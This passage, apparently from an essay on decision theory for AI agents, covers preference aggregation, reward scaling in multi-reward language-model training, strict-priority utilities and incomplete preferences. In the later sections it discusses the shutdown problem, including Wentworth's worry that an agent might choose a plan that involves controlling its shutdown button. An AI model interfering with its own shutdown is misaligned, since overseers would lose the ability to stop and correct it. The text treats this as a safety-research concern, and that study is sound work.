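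We can also start from strict preferences and derive Pareto indifference. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an essay on how an AI should combine people's preferences, assumes that the whole prefers one option to another whenever every member does, and that the members all share a strict preference between at least one pair of options. For the job seeker, the best and worst jobs are such a pair. If two lotteries, X and Y, are equally good for both goals, we can add a tiny chance of the best job to X and an equal chance of the worst job to Y. The altered X is then better for both goals, so the person prefers it, however small the chance. By continuity, they can't strictly prefer the original Y to the original X. The same argument with X and Y swapped shows that they can't strictly prefer X either, so they are indifferent.

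### Goals that come with different probabilities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that we use the same probabilities for every goal. This is natural when the goals are one person's pay and free days, but an agent may serve people who disagree about the facts. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that has to divide a cake between two people. Each gives a whole cake a utility of 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the colour, but one is 90 percent sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90 percent sure it will be green.

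If the robot splits the cake, each person gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to whoever was right about the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet. But a robot with fixed weights won't carry it out. Suppose it gives a weight of r to the person who expected red and 1 − r to the person who expected green. Once it sees the cake, it compares 30r, 20 and 30(1 − r). It gives everything to the person who expected red only if r is at least 2/3, and everything to the person who expected green only if r is at most 1/3, so no single r makes it carry out the bet.

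Critch and Russell prove that when a robot serves people with different beliefs, the weights in a Pareto-optimal policy have to shift towards whoever predicted the robot's observations better. For example, two people might each start with a weight of 0.5 and disagree about the colour of a cake the robot will divide between them. If the cake is red, the weight of the person who expected red rises to 0.9, the other person's falls to 0.1, and the person who expected red gets the whole cake.

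The bet is attractive only because the two people disagree. For any single probability of red, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the split produces 40. Critch and Russell assume that each person knows the other's beliefs and still doesn't change their mind. Pitis prefers that the agent apply one set of probabilities, such as its own, to everyone's goals. He notes that settling such bets leads to worse results when the agent is better informed than the people it serves.

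### Weighted sums without a consistent agent

Harsanyi's conditions already assume that the agent's overall preferences satisfy the axioms. Someone torn between several goals may have circular preferences instead, and would have to go against at least one of those preferences to follow any utility function. *A fungibility theorem* (Stiennon, 2013) points out that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't explain why they should follow a utility function, or which one to choose.

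Stiennon gives a reason based on a theorem he credits to Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who writes about AI. The agent chooses a policy, which is a plan for what to do in every situation it might meet. We score each policy by the expected value of each goal. We also assume that following one policy with probability p and another otherwise counts as a policy. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy is a Pareto improvement on it. The theorem is that every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of these expected values, where no weight is negative and not all are zero.

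With two goals, we can draw the proof. Suppose the job seeker has four plans for finding work, with these expected scores:

| | Pay | Free days |
|---|---|---|
| Plan W | 10 | 0 |
| Plan X | 8 | 6 |
| Plan Y | 0 | 10 |
| Plan Z | 4 | 7 |

We can plot each plan as a point on a graph, with pay on the horizontal axis and free days on the vertical axis. A coin toss between W and X gives expected scores halfway between theirs, and other odds give the other points on the line from W to X. All the possible mixtures of the plans together fill a triangle with corners at W, X and Y, and plan Z lies inside it.

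A Pareto improvement on X would lie above X, to its right, or both, and the triangle doesn't reach into that quarter of the sheet. The triangle and the quarter are both convex, meaning that each contains the straight line between any two of its points, so we can draw a straight line through X that separates them. This line can't slope upwards to the right, because it would then cut through the quarter. Its equation is therefore ax + by = c, where the weights a and b are not negative. One such line is x + y = 14, which weights the goals equally. X then scores 14, Z scores 11, and W and Y score 10 each.

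X is a corner, so other lines through it also work, and X remains the best plan as long as the weight of pay is between half and three times the weight of free days. But at (4, 8), halfway between X and Y, only the line x + 2y = 20 works, so free days must have exactly twice the weight of pay.

*Proof of fungibility theorem*, Stiennon's appendix, covers any finite number of goals. It doesn't guarantee that a Pareto-optimal policy exists. An agent that could always get a little more would have none, but there is one if the set of achievable scores is bounded and includes its edges. Conversely, if all the weights are positive, a policy with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal. If a weight is zero, it may not be. For example, if free days have zero weight, (10, 0) ties with (10, 5).

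The theorem also assumes that a higher expected value for one goal, with no loss to the others, is always an improvement. A commenter on Stiennon's article describes an agent that can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. It survives for roughly as many days as it has units of the scarcer resource. A coin toss between all food and all water gives it 500 units of each on average, which is better for both goals than 100 of each. But the agent would die after a day instead of living for about a hundred days.

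Another commenter replies that the agent has only one goal, survival, and that food and water are means to it. This reply works for food and water, but the same problem arises for goals people value for their own sake, such as pay and free days when they are complements.

### Options that weighted sums miss

If the job seeker can't mix plans, Z is Pareto optimal, because X has fewer free days than Z, Y has less pay, and W has no free days. But no weights make Z the best plan. Z scores at least as high as X only if free days have at least four times the weight of pay, and at least as high as Y only if free days have at most 4/3 times the weight of pay.

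When mixing is possible, this is no loss, because a coin toss between X and Y has expected scores of (4, 8), a Pareto improvement on Z. But there may be a rule against deciding by lot. The person may also care about balance in what they actually get, and the coin toss ends in either (8, 6) or (0, 10).

The job seeker can reach Z by setting a minimum instead of a weight. If they want the highest pay with a free-days score of at least 7, they choose Z. If they can mix plans and only the average has to reach 7, the same rule gives a 75 percent chance of X and a 25 percent chance of Y, which scores (6, 7).

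Even when mixing is possible, the weights may not determine a single best policy. With weights of 1 and 2, X and Y both score 20, and so does every mixture of them. Someone who strictly prefers a coin toss because it is fair, as in Diamond's example, can't express that preference by adjusting the weights.

### Different choices, different weights

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that an agent can make a Pareto-optimal choice every time without always maximising the same weighted sum. His example was Nash bargaining, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 for people who have to reach an agreement. For each option, it multiplies together how much each person would gain compared with having no agreement, then picks the option with the largest product.

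Suppose an agent with two goals follows this rule, and both goals score 0 if it does nothing. In one situation it can choose (10, 0), (0, 10) or any mixture of them. The product is largest for an even mixture, which scores (5, 5). In another situation it can choose (20, 0), (0, 10) or any mixture of them. An even mixture is again best and scores (10, 5). Both choices are Pareto optimal, but (5, 5) has the highest weighted sum only if the weights are equal, and (10, 5) only if the second goal has twice the weight of the first. We have to apply Nash's rule to find the right weights, and doing so already determines the agent's choice. Dai asked why anyone would bother to construct the sum after that.

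Stiennon replied that the agent should choose its policy in advance. If it has a probability for each situation it might face, and can commit itself, then it makes only one choice. Suppose the two situations are equally likely. Applying Nash's rule to each as it arises gives average scores of (7.5, 5). The agent could instead plan to take (0, 10) in the first situation and (20, 0) in the second. This averages (10, 5), which is better for the first goal and no worse for the second. The agent would make the same choices with any fixed weights that value a point on the second goal at more than one but less than two points on the first. The agent loses by using different rates on different occasions, as in the argument for consistent prices.

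Under this plan, the agent gets nothing for one of its goals whichever situation arises, which the averages don't show. The weights also now depend on the agent's beliefs. Suppose it applies Nash's rule once, to the policy as a whole. If the first situation has a 90 percent chance, the best policy averages (5.5, 5.5) and implies equal weights. If the second has a 90 percent chance, the best policy averages (10, 5), and the second goal has twice the weight. Stiennon accepted this point and added to the article that a policy that is a Pareto improvement given today's beliefs might not have been one given yesterday's, and that it isn't clear which beliefs the agent should use. He and Dai also agreed that an agent whose policy maximises a weighted sum doesn't have to choose its actions by calculating that sum.

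Pareto optimality is also a low standard. Carlsmith discusses a theorem with the same geometry, in which possible worlds replace goals and probabilities replace weights. In his example, a farmer wants apples. Planting apples yields ten apples in a normal world, while planting carrots yields five apples in a strange world. A farmer who is 99 percent sure that the world is normal but plants carrots expects 0.05 apples instead of 9.9. Yet the choice is Pareto optimal, because nothing else does as well in the strange world. Similarly, a job seeker who cares far more about pay than free days can choose plan Y without passing up a Pareto improvement. Plan Y is a bad choice by the job seeker's own weights, but the theorem only requires that some set of weights fit the choice.

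### Scaling by range

Someone choosing between jobs can find their weights by considering gambles or swings, as in the previous section. John Broome thinks comparisons between people work similarly. On his view, as Nebel describes it, our judgement about whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another determines how their utilities compare.

We can't always make such judgements. For example, someone unsure which moral theory is right might want to give weight to each, without knowing how to compare amounts of wrongness between them. We could instead use a formula that treats the scales equally. The simplest is to rescale each one so that its worst option gets 0 and its best gets 1, then add them. When the scales belong to different people, economists call this relative utilitarianism.

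The result depends on which options we include. Suppose A scores 10 on one goal and 0 on another, B scores 4 and 10, and C scores 0 and 4. Both scales run from 0 to 10, so B wins. Now add an option D, which scores 0 and −20. It is worse than A and B on both goals, and no better than C on either, so nobody would choose it. But the second scale now runs from −20 to 10, and A wins:

| Option | Scores | Total without D | Total with D |
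|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0.67 = 1.67 |
| B | (4, 10) | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 |
| C | (0, 4) | 0 + 0.4 = 0.4 | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| D | (0, −20) | | 0 + 0 = 0 |

After we added D, a point on the first goal was worth three points on the second instead of one.

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that a choice between two options should sometimes depend on options that aren't on offer. They use an example by David Pearce, in which we have to choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of the children get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, which y would cure. If we know only how each child ranks x and y, x seems better, because four of the five prefer it. We can see how little the extra toy matters by comparing it with possibilities that aren't on offer, such as one of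 the four children dying.

Peitler and Schlag prove that each of two versions of range scaling is the only rule that meets its own set of conditions. In both versions, the overall preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, favour every Pareto improvement and treat all individuals alike. The first version sets the range by the options on offer, and the second by every option possible in the setting. In the children's case, the first gives x a total of 4 and y a total of 1, so it picks x. The second picks y, because one toy is a tiny part of the range between dying and having 1,001 toys.

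In both versions, an option also makes no difference to the result if, for each individual, it is exactly as good as some lottery over the remaining options. An option that scored (0, 2) would therefore leave the ranking of A, B and C unchanged. D can change that ranking because it is worse for the second goal than any lottery over A, B and C.

If the range is set by everything possible, the ranking doesn't change with which options are available. If D is always possible, A beats B whether or not D is available. But someone has to decide what counts as possible. Peitler and Schlag criticise an earlier proposal because it lets a planner justify almost any decision by choosing which outcomes count as relevant. Their own version leaves some room for this too, since they take the set of possible alternatives as given.

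Range scaling can also exaggerate small differences. *Gains from trade* describes a bargain between a slug and a republic that controls a galaxy, in which the republic can gain only a leaf. If we scale the republic's utility so that the step from its present position to its best outcome counts as 1, we enormously inflate the value of the leaf. Similarly, if every job paid between 45,000 and 45,100, range scaling would give that difference of 100 as much weight as the difference between 10 and 40 free days.

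Range scaling is equivalent to giving every swing 100 points in swing weighting, without asking the person. There is no general reason for one agent to weigh all its goals equally, though equal treatment is an attractive principle when weighing different people. Range scaling also gives a goal extra weight when its parts are listed separately, and people tend to do the same when they set weights themselves.

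### Scaling by variance

Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord prefer to scale by variance, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. We divide each goal's scores by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, and then add the results. They developed this method for moral theories, on the principle that theories we find equally credible should have equal influence.

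Range depends only on the two most extreme options, while variance depends on all of them. For example, one moral theory might give one option out of a hundred a value of 1 and the rest 0, while a second gives half of them 1 and half 0. Range scaling leaves both theories unchanged, but the first makes no difference to most choices, so we might think it has less than equal influence. Its standard deviation is about 0.1 and the second theory's is 0.5. After scaling both to a variance of 1, the gap between the best and worst options is about 10 for the first theory and 2 for the second. The first theory still affects few choices, but it outweighs the second in those it does affect.

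Variance scaling doesn't solve the problem with D. Without D, both goals have a standard deviation of about 4.1, and B wins. With D, the standard deviation of the second goal rises to about 11.3, and A beats B by 2.44 to 1.87.

Scaling by variance also depends on how we count options. Suppose that A and C each come in four versions that differ only in a trivial detail. With D still on the list, B now beats A by 2.18 to 2.12. Range scaling is unaffected, because the extra versions don't change the best or worst scores. To use variance, we need a principled way to decide how much each option counts, and we need to apply it before we see which option wins.

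### Several rewards in language-model training

The same choice comes up when developers train a language model with several rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for readable answers. A common training method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and answers with below-average rewards less likely.

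With several rewards, developers can add them before or after this scaling. Suppose the model writes four answers. A correct answer gets 1 point and a wrong one gets 0, while readability runs from 0 to 100:

| Answer | Correct | Readability | Add, then scale | Scale, then add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 20 | −1.35 | −0.34 |
| Second | 1 | 40 | −0.43 | 0.55 |
| Third | 0 | 60 | 0.43 | −0.55 |
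| Fourth | 0 | 80 | 1.35 | 0.34 |

If we add the rewards before scaling them, readability outweighs correctness, and training favours the two wrong answers. In *MO-GRPO* (2025), Yuki Ichihara and colleagues found that ordinary GRPO can improve one reward at the expense of the others in this way. They divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding, which is variance scaling with the group of answers as the set of options.

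Shih-Yang Liu and colleagues, in *GDPO* (2026), also scale each reward separately, and point out another problem with adding first. Suppose the model writes two answers to each question, and each of two rewards is either 0 or 1. In one group, the better answer earns one reward, and in another it earns both. The worse answer earns none in either group. If we add first, the results are −1 and 1 in both groups, so training doesn't favour the answer with two rewards any more strongly than the answer with one. If we scale first, the results are −1 and 1 in the first group and −2 and 2 in the second. GDPO then rescales the results over a larger batch of questions to keep their size stable.

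Scaling first also has the weaknesses of variance scaling. If the four readability scores were 47, 49, 51 and 53, the last column of the table would be the same, so a barely noticeable difference in style would have as much influence as a large one. The exchange rate between correctness and readability changes from question to question, depending on which answers the model writes. Developers can multiply each scaled reward by a weight, but that weight applies to a standard deviation, whose size varies between questions.

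The fourth answer in the table is wrong but still gets a positive result, because equal variance lets readability make up for the error. Liu and colleagues also try making an easier reward conditional on a harder one. If an answer earned its readability score only when it was correct, the four results would be 1.30, 2.51, −1.90 and −1.90, and training would favour both correct answers over both wrong ones.

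## Goals under strict priority and goals that cannot be compared

Trade-off weights make sense only if enough of one goal can make up for a loss in another and the agent can say how much is enough. A parent may insist that no saving of time could justify any extra risk to a child's life. A musician may be unable to say how much pay would compensate for giving up the clarinet. The parent's preferences violate continuity and the musician's violate completeness, so no single utility function represents either. But each can still satisfy the other three axioms, which is enough to represent their preferences with something close to a utility function.

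### Strict priority as a list of utilities

Hausner's theorem covers agents like the parent. If an agent satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, we can give each outcome a list of numbers instead of one number. To compare two lotteries, we average each entry and compare the first averages. If they are equal, we compare the second, and so on, as a dictionary orders words. For example, (2, 5) beats (1, 100) but loses to (2, 6).

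We can change the zero point and unit of each entry, as with an ordinary expected-utility scale, and add any multiple of the first entry to the second, all without changing the order. For example, adding ten times the first entry to the second turns (2, 5) and (1, 100) into (2, 25) and (1, 110). The order stays the same because the second entry matters only when the first entries are equal. So there is no exchange rate between the two goals to discover.

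The theorem leaves open how long the list has to be. Shakerinava and colleagues give a simple condition, Safety First, under which two entries are enough. The condition holds when one outcome is so bad that any lottery with a chance of it, however small, is worse than every lottery without it. If o† is the disaster, p and q are any lotteries that exclude it, and ε is any probability above zero, the agent strictly prefers q to εo† + (1 − ε)p.

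Suppose the parent prefers a short drive to a long one, and either to a fatal crash. They choose the short drive if it carries no risk, but a safe long drive if the short one carries any risk at all. These preferences violate continuity because no level of risk makes the parent indifferent between the two drives. With utilities of 1 for the short drive, 0 for the long drive and −M for a crash, where M is finite, the parent would be indifferent at a risk of 1/(M + 1) and would accept any smaller risk.

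Giving each lottery a number wouldn't work even if the numbers didn't have to be averages. For every probability of a crash, the short drive would need a higher number than the long drive with the same risk, which leaves a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different probabilities can't overlap, so each gap would have to contain a different fraction. But we can list all the fractions one by one and can't do this with the probabilities, so there are too few fractions for each gap to have its own.

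If the agent satisfies continuity among safe lotteries, two numbers per outcome can represent its preferences. We give each safe outcome the list (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility, and give the disaster (−1, 0). A lottery's expected first entry is then minus its probability of disaster. The agent picks the lottery with the lowest probability of disaster, and uses expected utility to choose between lotteries where that probability is the same.

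### Strict priority and constraints

The automated taxi that had to be fast while keeping its average safety score above a limit was an example of constrained optimisation. Shakerinava and colleagues compare this method with strict priority in a Markov decision process, a standard model in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and the agent's action.

They prove that if the process is finite and the agent discounts every goal, so that later gains and losses count for less, then strict priority always allows a policy that is best from every starting state, depends only on the current state, and never chooses at random. The same guarantee holds for an agent with a single reward, but not for constrained optimisation.

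For example, suppose a taxi can take a shortcut with a two-in-a-million risk of a crash, and its average risk must not exceed one in a million. If every trip starts near the shortcut and the other road is safe, the taxi does best by taking the shortcut on a random half of its trips. If half of the trips start elsewhere and carry no risk, it can take the shortcut every time. So its best choice at the shortcut depends on where its other trips start. Under strict priority, it would never take the shortcut. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute the difference to the axioms, because limits on averages violate independence as well as continuity.

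The proof doesn't quite cover their own Safety First model, where a disaster counts the same whenever it happens. To apply the theorem, we would have to discount later disasters or make a further assumption, such as that every run ends.

A third method is to subtract a penalty for risk from each plan's score, which amounts to a weighted sum. If an unsafe area lies between the agent and its target, strict priority and a limit of zero on risk both send the agent around the area, but a penalty may let it cut across. However, a large enough penalty can produce the same choices as strict priority when we know all the available plans. Suppose any two plans either have the same risk of disaster or differ in that risk by at least one in a million, and the second goal runs from 0 to 1. Then a penalty of more than a million for a disaster always leads to the same choice as strict priority.

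### When the smallest risk decides

Strict priority is a problem because the second goal matters only in exact ties, and real plans are almost never equally risky. Suppose the parent can drive across town in 20 minutes with a 1.000 in a million risk of a fatal crash, or take a three-hour route with a 0.999 in a million risk. Safety First requires the three-hour route. If a million parents took it, they would spend about 2.7 million extra hours on the road, and the expected number of fatal crashes would fall by 0.001. And since nobody can estimate risks to one part in a billion, the choice of route would often depend on errors in the estimates.

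In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Johan Gustafsson describes someone who would like a second candy bar but won't accept any chance of sudden death to get it. This person would pay a fixed amount to remove a chance of death, and would pay the same amount if the chance were a billion times smaller. Gustafsson calls this "almost" a money pump, because the person does get something for the money. If they explain their choices by saying that one outcome is infinitely better than the other, they should pay any finite amount for the tiniest improvement in their chances, which he considers fanatical.

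We could avoid this by setting a threshold. If the parent treats every risk below two in a million as acceptable, they can take the 20-minute route. But just above the threshold, a tiny difference in risk again outweighs any amount of time. Small risks also add up. A taxi company that accepts a risk of one in a million on each trip has about a 63 percent chance of at least one crash in a million trips.

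Another option is slack, which Kyle Wray and colleagues used in a 2015 planning algorithm. The agent finds the best value it can achieve for the first goal, keeps every option that comes close enough to it, and chooses among these by the second goal. Suppose we allow a slack of one in a million for these routes:

| | Risk of a crash (per million) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow route | 1.0 | 60 |
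| Middle route | 1.8 | 40 |
| Fast route | 2.6 | 20 |

When only two routes are open, the agent prefers the middle route to the slow one, the fast route to the middle one, and the slow route to the fast one, so its preferences are circular. When all three are open, it takes the middle route, but if the slow route closes, it switches to the fast one, even though it wouldn't have taken the slow route anyway.

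A large finite weight avoids these problems. In the earlier example of a self-driving car, a successful trip scored 10 and a crash about −10 million. Reducing the risk of a crash by one in a billion is then worth 0.01, so the car would accept only a very small delay to achieve this. But somebody has to choose the weight, and strict priority is appealing partly because it avoids that choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that strict priority is appropriate only for goals that can't be traded off, and that such goals may be uncommon.

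Strict priority is easier to defend when the first goal is to obey an instruction. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, apply it to the shutdown problem, which is to design an AI agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise does its work well. If the agent adds a utility for obeying to a utility for its task, a valuable enough task can outweigh the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues therefore put obedience first and let the task decide only among obedient actions. But an agent that isn't sure its attempt to obey will succeed is in the same position as the parent, and would give up any amount of useful work to make obedience slightly more likely.

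### The small-improvement argument

The musician's problem is different, because they don't put either goal first. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* discusses the example of choosing between a career as a clarinettist and a career in law. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang made a well-known argument that such cases involve more than indifference. Suppose the law job pays 59 thousand. The argument has four premises:

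- The person doesn't strictly prefer either career to the other.
- They strictly prefer the law job at 60 thousand to the same job at 59.
- They don't strictly prefer the law job at 60 to the clarinet.
- Their preferences are transitive, so if they were indifferent between the clarinet and law at 59, they would strictly prefer law at 60 to the clarinet.

So they aren't indifferent between the clarinet and law at 59. Since they don't prefer either, their preferences are incomplete. Raz concluded that such options can't be compared. Chang thinks they may be comparable in a fourth way, which she calls being "on a par".

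Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, objects that the argument also works in reverse. If we assume completeness instead of transitivity, the person must be indifferent between the clarinet and each law job, although they prefer one law job to the other, so indifference isn't transitive. This seems natural in Gustafsson's example of someone who can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three, but can between one and three. To reject completeness rather than transitivity, we need a separate reason to trust transitivity more. Gustafsson's money pumps don't provide one, because his argument for the full transitivity axiom assumes completeness.

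The person may have a ranking but not know what it is. Someone who has never worked as a lawyer may not know how much they would enjoy it. Ignorance is a less convincing explanation when the person knows both options well. In Chang's example, someone has just tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and still can't say that one tastes better or that they taste equally good. Not having made the comparison yet doesn't count as a gap either. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which doesn't store the answer to every sum but has a way to work it out.

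Others say these cases show vagueness. If someone is losing their hair, there may be no fact about whether they are bald yet. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the musician likes law at least as much as the clarinet. If their preferences are incomplete, by contrast, that claim is false. The small-improvement argument doesn't show which reading is correct, because both explain why an extra thousand doesn't produce a clear preference.

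Edmonds argues in *The Possible Incommensurability of Utilities and the Learning of Goals* that inferring the person's ranking from the career they eventually choose makes the explanation circular. A utility function meant to explain that choice can't be derived from it alone and has to predict other choices too. Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone who has to choose between incomparable options may choose differently next time. A system that learns from these choices and assumes complete preferences will then treat the incomparability as irrationality.

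A person with a gap in their preferences can still choose sensibly by taking any option that isn't worse than another one on offer. If the options are the clarinet, law at 59 and law at 60, this rules out only law at 59. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, study this argument and two variants, and conclude that none of them necessarily creates a problem for rational choice. They suggest that a problem arises only if the preferences are complete.

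### Sets of utilities that must agree

Robert Aumann began the study of expected utility without completeness in 1962. *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) proved that an agent who satisfies the other axioms, with a suitable version of continuity, has a set of utility functions instead of one. The agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when every function in the set gives L at least as high an expected utility as M. If some functions give L a higher expected utility and others give M a higher one, the agent does not weakly prefer either one. If the set contains only one function, this is ordinary expected utility.

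One way to get such a set is to know the trade-off weights only roughly. Suppose a job seeker's combined utility is a weighted sum, but all they can say is that the weight of pay is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The weight of free days is whatever remains. With the earlier single-goal utilities, we get:

| | Pay | Free days | Utility if pay has weight 0.4 | Utility if pay has weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
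| Bank | 1 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| School | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The school is best at both ends of the range and therefore at every weight in between, so the person can choose it without settling the weights. They can't rank the bank against the library. A small raise at the library wouldn't change that, because the library's score for pay would have to rise from 0 to about 0.57 before it matched the bank at every weight. This is the pattern in the small-improvement argument. The same set of weights could also represent vague preferences, if each weight is one acceptable way to make them precise.

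Comparing options only in pairs can fail to rule out an option that the person should reject. Suppose a fourth job scores 0.45 on both goals, so its utility is 0.45 at every weight. It beats the bank when pay has a weight of 0.4 and the library when pay has a weight of 0.7, so neither is better than it at every weight in the range. But at each of those weights, either the bank or the library is worth at least 0.5. A coin toss between them is worth exactly 0.5 at every weight, so the person prefers the toss to the fourth job.

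When each member of a group has a set of utility functions, the group has to decide how much of its members' doubt to keep. Kurata and Nakamura describe a case where some people prefer policy A to policy B and the rest can't compare them. The usual Pareto principle doesn't apply, because not everyone prefers A, but everyone agrees that B isn't at least as good as A. If the group has to respect this kind of agreement too, then for every way of picking one utility function from each member's set, the group's set must contain a weighted sum of those functions. Under the usual principle alone, the group could keep just a few of these sums and ignore the rest of its members' doubts.

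### Trades that exploit a gap

Incomplete preferences might still cost someone money. Suppose the musician has the law job at 60 thousand. Someone offers to swap it for the clarinet job, and then to swap the clarinet job for the law job at 59 thousand. The musician has no preference between the two jobs in either swap, so they may accept both offers. They then have their original job at a thousand less in pay.

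An agent with circular preferences wants to make every trade in a money pump, whereas the musician is free to make these trades but may stop after the first. Even so, we might expect a sensible agent to rule out the loss that comes from making them all.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, argued in 2023 that no theorem shows an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid this kind of loss. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish which preferences expected utility can represent, but they don't deal with losses. The complete class theorem does, and it works like the theorem about Pareto-optimal policies, with probabilities in place of weights. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

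A critic in the comments replied that every theorem has assumptions, and proved that an agent can avoid losing money in a circle of trades only if its preferences aren't circular. The critic noted that this proof also assumes completeness, because the agent has to name a price for every swap. Thornley and the critic agreed on what the theorems show but disagreed about whether other writers had misdescribed them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sides with Thornley and adds that many decision theorists don't consider completeness a requirement of rationality. They require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences can be filled in some consistent way.

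Thornley also proposes a rule that prevents the loss, which is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. Once the musician has given up law at 60 for the clarinet, they must refuse law at 59. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they don't prefer law at 59 to the clarinet.

The rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule excludes B because B is worse than A. This would force the agent to act against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But by transitivity, C would then also be worse than A, and an agent that could foresee this would have kept A.

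### Gustafsson's reply

Like Hammond, Gustafsson thinks that a choice should depend only on the options that are still available. By the time the musician compares the clarinet with law at 59, the job at 60 is gone, and he sees no reason why it should still matter. If he is right, the musician can't rely on the rule. They might instead protect themselves by refusing the first swap, since it could lead to law at 59 and couldn't lead to anything better than law at 60. Gustafsson shows that this kind of caution can itself cost money. Suppose the musician has law at 60 and knows that these offers will come in order until they accept one:

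| | If they accept | If they refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Offer 1 | Law at 59 | Go on to offer 2 |
| Offer 2 | Law at 58 | Go on to offer 3 |
| Offer 3 | Clarinet at 40 | Go on to offer 4 |
| Offer 4 | Clarinet at 39 | Keep law at 60 |

Suppose they can't compare any of these law jobs with either clarinet job. We can work backwards from the last offer. They might accept or refuse offer 4. They would accept offer 3, which gives them the clarinet at 40, because refusing it could leave them with the clarinet at 39 and couldn't lead to anything they prefer. Offer 2 is then a choice between law at 58 and the clarinet at 40, and they might take either. So they accept offer 1, which gives them law at 59, because refusing it could leave them with law at 58 and couldn't lead to anything they prefer. They lose a thousand, although they could have kept law at 60 by refusing every offer.

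With Thornley's rule, the musician could safely refuse all four offers. At offer 4 they would refuse the clarinet at 39 because they had already turned it down at 40. So the argument depends on whether an agent may take past options into account, as Buchak's agents do when they stick to a plan. Gustafsson says that abandoning a plan is not irrational if you don't prefer keeping to it. That may be true, but an agent can also keep to the plan without acting against any preference. His argument therefore doesn't show that agents with incomplete preferences have to lose money.

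### Does the rule fill in the gaps?

John Wentworth, who also writes about AI, suggested that an agent with gaps in its preferences should trade only for something it strictly prefers. This agent would never swap law at 60 for the clarinet. But if it had law at 59 and could swap it for the clarinet, then swap the clarinet for law at 60, it would refuse the first trade and miss the raise.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen develops a version of Thornley's rule that avoids both mistakes. The agent compares whole plans, including future trades. At each step it sets aside plans that are worse than another available plan, then any remaining plans that were worse than another plan at an earlier step. Petersen proves that an agent who looks ahead this way never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Instead of full transitivity, the result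 needs only that no cycle of weak preferences includes a strict one.

Wentworth objected that once an agent following the rule has picked a plan, it may in practice act as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. This matters because Thornley hopes to solve the shutdown problem by giving an AI agent no preference about when it shuts down. Wentworth worried that the agent might pick a plan that involves controlling the shutdown button, and then carry it out.

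Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water, and might do so if we offered it the same choice again. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to keep an agent from interfering with the button, and says Thornley's proposal has further conditions to prevent this.

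The rule can fill in some gaps if the agent gets an offer it didn't foresee. Suppose the musician swaps law at 60 for the clarinet without foreseeing that someone might later offer law at 59. They now have to refuse that offer every time, as if they preferred the clarinet. Petersen studies cases like this that involve no chance events, and proves that new options can remove only a limited number of gaps, however many choices the agent goes on to make.

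## Goals about whole sequences of events

Thornley's rule makes an agent's choices depend on the options it has already turned down. Many goals also depend on the past. For example, helping a friend move house today keeps a promise if you made one last week, but otherwise the same work is just a favour.

### Final states, single events and whole sequences

A sequence is an ordered series of events or states that we treat as one outcome. An agent with preferences over sequences compares whole sequences, such as one week with another. In two simpler cases, we need to look only at parts of the sequence.

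A chess player who only wants to win cares about the final state. A win in 20 moves is as good as a win in 80, so the utility of a game depends only on how it ends. A video game player who wants to collect coins cares about single events. Each coin is worth the same whenever they pick it up and whatever they did before, so we can give each step a number, called a step reward, that depends only on the current state and action. The utility of the game is the sum of these step rewards.

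Neither approach works if you want to visit the bank and the post office and then go home. You end up at home, but you would also be there if you had never gone out. If we instead give a point for each visit to the bank or the post office, two trips to the bank score as much as one trip to each. Giving more points for the post office doesn't help, because two trips to the post office then score more than one trip to each.

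Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem still applies to goals like this. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out, an agent whose preferences over lotteries of sequences satisfy the four axioms has a utility for every sequence. But the axioms alone don't relate the utility of one sequence to that of another. If an agent chooses between two actions at each of 20 steps, there are over a million sequences of actions, and each could need its own number. Scoring each action separately at each step would take only 40 numbers.

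The agent may also have to consider its whole past before each choice. In an example from Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, an agent can reach the same state by two routes, and how it prefers to continue depends on which route it took.

### A preference for variety

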